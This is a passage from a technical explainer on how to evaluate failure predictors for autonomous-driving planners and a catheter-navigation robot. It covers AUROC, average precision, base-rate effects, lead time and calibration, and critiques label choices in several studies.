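Cheng and colleagues also set their thresholds on validation drives, aiming for false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe frames. Their published precision and recall imply rates of about 7% and 1.9% on the highway test drives. The validation and test drives used the same simulated road, but the validation set contained only 25 drives, which is probably too few to set a threshold accurately.

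### AUROC and average precision

AUROC and average precision are two common metrics that don't require a threshold, because both depend only on the order of the risk scores. AUROC is the chance that a random failure ranks above a random success. Average precision measures how many false alarms come with each failure caught. With moments ranked from most to least risky, it is the average of the precision calculated at each failure in the list.

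Suppose a predictor ranks ten moments and the two real failures come first and fourth. Each failure can be paired with eight successes, and 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first failure and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75.

Suppose successes were ten times as common, with the new ones spread through the ranking like the old. The second failure would drop from 4th to 22nd place. AUROC would still be 0.875, but average precision would fall to (1 + 2/22)/2, or about 0.55.

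*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to testing image-analysis software, points out that random guessing has an average precision equal to the base rate. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore far better than guessing if 1% of moments are failures, but no better if 30% are. The guide also gives a simulated example with rare failures in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32.

Many researchers conclude that AUROC is misleading for rare events. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes this, because AUROC has the same meaning at every base rate. *Resolving power* (2023) describes how estimates of average precision are imprecise when the test set contains few failures. It makes sense to report both metrics alongside the base rate.

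Changing the window can move the two scores in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues tested the same predictor for the planner DriveTransformer with three windows.

| Warning window | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.856 | 0.176 |
| 2 seconds | 0.833 | 0.261 |
| 3 seconds | 0.803 | 0.315 |

A longer window adds earlier moments with fewer signs of trouble, so AUROC falls. It also makes failures a larger share of all moments, which raises average precision. Reporting only one of these scores could make either the shortest or the longest window look best, depending on the score.

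### False alarms when failures are rare

Most tests contain far more failures than ordinary driving does, and precision depends heavily on that difference. If p is the base rate, r the share of failures caught and f the share of normal moments that raise a false alarm, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a predictor catches 85% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of normal windows, on a road where one window in 1,000 is a failure. In 100,000 windows, it catches 85 of the 100 failures and raises 19,980 false alarms in the other 99,900 windows. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 85/20,065, or about 0.4%.

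If each window lasts two seconds and none overlap, a false alarm comes every ten seconds on average. The same predictor would have a precision of 81% on a test set in which half the windows are failures, as in Kuhn's. To reach even 50% precision on the road while catching 85 failures, it would have to cut false alarms from 20% of normal windows to less than 0.1%.

*High-Resolution Road Vehicle Collision Prediction for the City of Montreal* (2019) presents a model that predicts when and where collisions will happen in the city. The model raises false alarms in 13% of cases without a collision. Only about one case in 17,000 involves a collision, so the expected precision is 0.04%. The researchers tested the model on only a sample of the collision-free cases, which makes precision look much higher. They consider 0.04% too low for predicting individual accidents, but the model can still show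 where the risk is above average.

Computer security has the same problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the base-rate argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that false-alarm rates have improved only slightly since.

Counting whole drives instead of frames can show how intrusive the alarms would be. With the looser threshold, Cheng and colleagues' predictor raised at least one alarm before each of the 25 highway crashes. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives without a crash, so its precision for whole drives was 37.3%. The false-alarm rate was 7% per frame but 84% per drive, even though the crash-free drives lasted only about 22 seconds on average.

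### Lead time and calibration

Lead time is the interval between the first alarm and the failure. Liang and colleagues count a missed failure as zero, because an average over only the caught failures would favor a predictor that warned very early of one crash and missed the rest. They compared their predictor with an older method that measures how much the car's plans and controls change from one step to the next. For DriveTransformer, their predictor raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.833 and marked twice as many of the dangerous frames, but it warned of 49.7% of failures, compared with 50.5% for the older method. The average lead time rose only from 0.63 to 0.70 seconds.

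A long lead time can also come from a stray alarm that happened to precede a crash. Cheng and colleagues found that one rule-based method raised an alarm in 3 of the 25 highway drives that ended in a crash, but never within three seconds of the impact. Their own predictor had a median lead time of 4.2 seconds on the highway, so more than half of its first alarms also came before the three-second window. Some of these may have come before a crash by chance, given how many safe drives had alarms. Chance can't explain all of the predictor's success, though, because the predictor marked 49% of the frames within the window.

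Calibration matters when the car uses the risk as a probability, for example to weigh a possible crash against the drawbacks of braking. A predictor is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed failure rates, so that about 20% of the moments with a predicted risk of 20% end in failure. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the predictor ranks moments by risk, and halving every predicted risk would leave that ranking unchanged.

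*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting the errors of language models, uses the Brier score, which partly measures calibration. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Like average precision, it depends on the base rate. If 1% of moments are failures, a predictor that always outputs 1% gets an almost perfect score of 0.0099 but gives no warning of any failure.

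Finally, a test can measure how often the system still fails after it hands control to a person in its riskiest moments. Pacchiardi and colleagues do something similar by plotting accuracy against the share of cases rejected. They prefer measures that evaluate the system and its predictor together, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable and would rank first on predictability alone.

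### The audit of VAD and LaneSegNet

In their September 2026 preprint, Advani and colleagues used several of these scores to examine the common assumption that a driving model's internal features contain warning signs absent from the car's motion and the finished plan. These features are the numbers the model computes between receiving its images and producing its plan. Many failure predictors, including RiskMonitor and Liang and colleagues' predictor, take them as input.

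Advani and colleagues trained a small network on 512 internal features of the planner VAD, and another of the same kind on 24 simple inputs: nine numbers for the car's current state, three for the route command and twelve for the coordinates of the planned path. With failure defined as an ADE above two metres, the network using internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868 and the one using simple inputs reached 0.924. Using both sets gave 0.917, so adding the internal features to the simple inputs did not improve the result.

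The result depends on giving the simple predictor all of its inputs. Advani and colleagues tested several subsets of them on the broader label, which also counts any collision that the human path avoided. The simple predictor scored 0.753 with the car's motion and command, and 0.815 with the planned path and command. The internal features scored higher than either subset, at 0.844, but all the simple inputs together scored 0.900. Researchers who compared the internal features with only one of those two subsets would have concluded that internal features were necessary.

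Under that label, VAD failed in 31.4% of moments. If a person took over in the 20% of moments predicted to be riskiest, the failure rate in the rest would be 20.0% with a predictor that uses the internal features and 17.1% with one that uses the simple inputs. Even a perfect predictor would leave a failure rate of 14.2%, because there are more failures than handovers.

Advani and colleagues also tried using unusual images as a warning sign. For VAD, this was no better than guessing when it used features from the front camera (0.500) and barely better when it used features from VAD's overhead view of the scene (0.526).

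The second model in the audit, LaneSegNet, draws lane maps from camera images. A failure was an average error above 0.5 metres in the drawn lanes that matched a real one, so a lane that LaneSegNet missed altogether didn't count as an error. Unusual internal features predicted failures better for LaneSegNet than for the first model, with an AUROC of up to 0.729, and a network trained to predict failures from the internal features reached 0.780. A network that received only the finished lane map reached 0.825, and adding the internal features again brought no reliable gain.

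Internal features may still be useful despite the audit's results. The audit covers two models and small predictor networks, and larger networks might extract more from the features. Its predictors also learned from the dataset's training scenes, which VAD probably trained on too. VAD's features may look different in familiar scenes than in new ones, which could have put the predictor that relied on them at a disadvantage.

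Liang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since their predictor, which used internal features, ranked moments better than three methods based on plans, controls and forecasts. But none of those methods was a network trained on the car's motion, command and planned path, which was the strongest comparison in the audit. When Liang and colleagues retrained their DriveTransformer predictor without the features for the car's own motion and plan, it caught 31% of failures, down from 50%. Much of that information may also be available outside the driving model.

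### When the plan is part of the label

The 0.924 for ADE is partly circular because the predictor receives one of the two paths that the label compares. It only has to estimate the other, the human's path, which the car's current motion usually predicts well over three seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second on a straight road and the model plans to slow immediately to 6. If the human keeps going at 10, the planned position falls four metres further behind the human's every second, and the ADE is seven metres. A predictor could flag this plan as a failure from the car's speed and the planned path alone, so it would flag the plan whether the road was empty or a child was standing in it.

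The predictor can fairly use the planned path, because a real car has its plan before it moves and the predictor never receives the human path. But an AUROC of 0.924 shows only that disagreement with the human is easy to predict. The score could be just as high if the predictor had no information about danger.

Circularity also gives the planned path an advantage over internal features. Advani and colleagues therefore added two labels that depend on the positions of other road users and the edge of the road, which are missing from the simple inputs. The table compares all six labels, with AUROC first and average precision second in each pair of figures.

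| Failure if | Base rate | Internal features | Motion, command and planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE exceeds 2 m, or the plan adds a collision | 31.4% | 0.844 / 0.712 | 0.900 / 0.839 |
| ADE exceeds 2 m | at most 31.4% | 0.868 / 0.724 | 0.924 / 0.855 |
| The plan is over 1 m to one side of the human path | 31.5% | 0.875 / 0.763 | 0.909 / 0.827 |
| Heading differs from the human's by over 10° | not stated | 0.910 / 0.622 | 0.922 / 0.691 |
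| The plan comes within 1 m of a road user | 12.8% | 0.705 / 0.226 | 0.703 / 0.229 |
| The plan touches the road edge and the human path does not | 15.3% | 0.780 / 0.365 | 0.818 / 0.454 |

The labels based on the human path have much higher scores than the road-edge and near-miss labels. Some of the gap in average precision comes from the base rates. We can adjust for this by placing each score on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for perfect prediction. With the simple inputs, the sideways label reaches 75%, the road-edge label 36% and the near-miss label 12%. The failures that most resemble danger are therefore the hardest to predict, even for a network trained on them.

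Even these two labels are imperfect measures of danger, because the recorded traffic cannot react and the road-edge label does not count any contact that the human path also made. Collision appears only in the first row, combined with ADE, so the audit has no result for collision alone.

### Recognising the turn instead of the failure

Another problem with the heading label is that the turn command alone predicts it with an AUROC of 0.795, because disagreement is much more common in turns. When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, every predictor performed close to chance. The sideways label has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its failure rate rises from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best AUROC is about 0.70 instead of 0.909.

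Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same effect in language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software. One agent attempted two tasks ten times each and succeeded nine times on the first but once on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Its AUROC within either task is 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score. In the paper's data, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC compared attempts at different tasks.

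A driving team can run the same check in a simulator by sending the car through one junction many times, with small changes in starting position and traffic, and measuring AUROC among those runs only. A predictor that only recognises difficult junctions would score about 0.5. It could still help to plan a route around them, but it could not help to decide when to brake on a particular approach.

### Testing across definitions

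For every row of the audit's VAD table, Advani and colleagues trained and tested the predictor on the same label. The table therefore can't show whether a predictor trained on departures from the human path would warn of a near miss. To find out, a team has to train a predictor on one definition of failure and test it on the others.

The team first labels the same moments under each definition of failure it is considering, such as departure from the human path, road departure and collision. It then trains one predictor per definition, using the same inputs and the same split of drives, and scores every predictor against each definition's labels. For comparison, it also trains a simple predictor for each definition using only the car's speed and turn command. An invented result might look like this, with AUROC in each cell.

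| Predictor | Tested on departure from the human path | Tested on collision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on departure | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trained on collision | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Speed and turn command only, trained on the label in each column | 0.80 | 0.66 |

A paper that tested the predictor only on departure would report 0.92. On collisions, the same predictor does worse than speed and turn command, so it would not help a team that wanted to prevent crashes. If it had scored 0.74 on collisions, departure labels, which are easier to collect, would have been almost as good as collision labels, and the team could have skipped collecting collisions.

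The base rates differ between columns, so the team should also compare the predictors at the same number of alarms. It could have each predictor flag the 1% of moments it rates riskiest and count the collisions that follow. It should then repeat the comparison separately for turns and straight roads.

No study appears to have run this test in full for driving. Advani and colleagues came closest with LaneSegNet. They kept the trained predictors and changed the error threshold for failure from 0.3 to 0.75 metres. The AUROC of the predictor with internal features stayed between 0.703 and 0.781, which suggests that the choice of threshold matters little, but every version of the label was based on the same kind of error. They also released labels for each frame under the different definitions, so another team could do the missing comparison for VAD.

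Liang and colleagues trained separate outputs for collisions with road users, collisions with static objects and broken rules, but tested each output only on its own kind of failure. Cheng and colleagues compared their predictor with time-to-collision and other simple rules, but predicted only collisions. The detector for the miniature city was compared with a plain speed limit, which did well on failures that involved speed but missed vehicles that drifted out of their lane.

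Testing on collisions is still difficult because a test set may contain few of them. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that a predictor can do well on substitute measures and still miss rare, extreme crashes. If a predictor catches 20 of 25 crashes, the number in Cheng and colleagues' highway test, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches is roughly 61% to 91%. That range is too wide to show which of two good predictors is better, though such a test could still identify a useless one.

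### From simulation to a physical robot

A predictor can also fail when only the setting changes, not the definition of failure. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to push and turn a catheter and guidewire through the veins of the head, towards a site for a brain implant. A second network predicted whether the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, or about 2.7 seconds in the simulator.

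The team took many of the precautions described above. They split the data by attempt, gave failures extra weight and fixed the warning threshold at 50% risk. They also tested on a second set of veins that neither network had trained on. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the predictor caught 205 of 206 failures and raised false alarms in 16 of 794 successes.

Robertshaw and colleagues then moved both networks to a physical robot and 3D-printed veins, where 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In those successful runs, the average risk stayed above the 50% threshold for much of the later part of the longer route and climbed to between 40% and 60% on the shorter one. The researchers attribute the rise during successful runs to differences between the simulator and the robot in the device's tracked movement, timing or image coordinates.

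In particular, the predictor may have relied on how long an attempt had lasted. Successful attempts in the simulator took 10 to 13 seconds on average, while an attempt that didn't reach the target could continue for about 60. The predictor also received a number for how far the attempt had progressed. If most failures were attempts that ran out of time, it could have caught them by learning that long attempts fail. The physical robot was slower, and its successful runs took between 85 and 188 seconds on average, so the same rule would raise false alarms during successful runs. A comparison with a simple timer would have tested this explanation.

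A similar comparison makes the calibration in simulation look less impressive. The Brier score on the longer route through the unfamiliar veins was 0.020, where 0 is perfect, but a predictor that always gave a risk of zero would have scored about 0.026 if every failed attempt lasted the full 60 seconds.

In some physical runs, the robot also responded to alarms, pulling the guidewire back for ten steps when the predicted risk of failure stayed above 80% for six. Robertshaw and colleagues did not run matched attempts without this response, so nobody can tell whether it prevented a failure or interrupted a run that would have succeeded. They recommend recalibrating the predictor on separate physical data, which will take many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of successful runs raise a false alarm, the team would need about 59 successful runs in a row without a false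 alarm.
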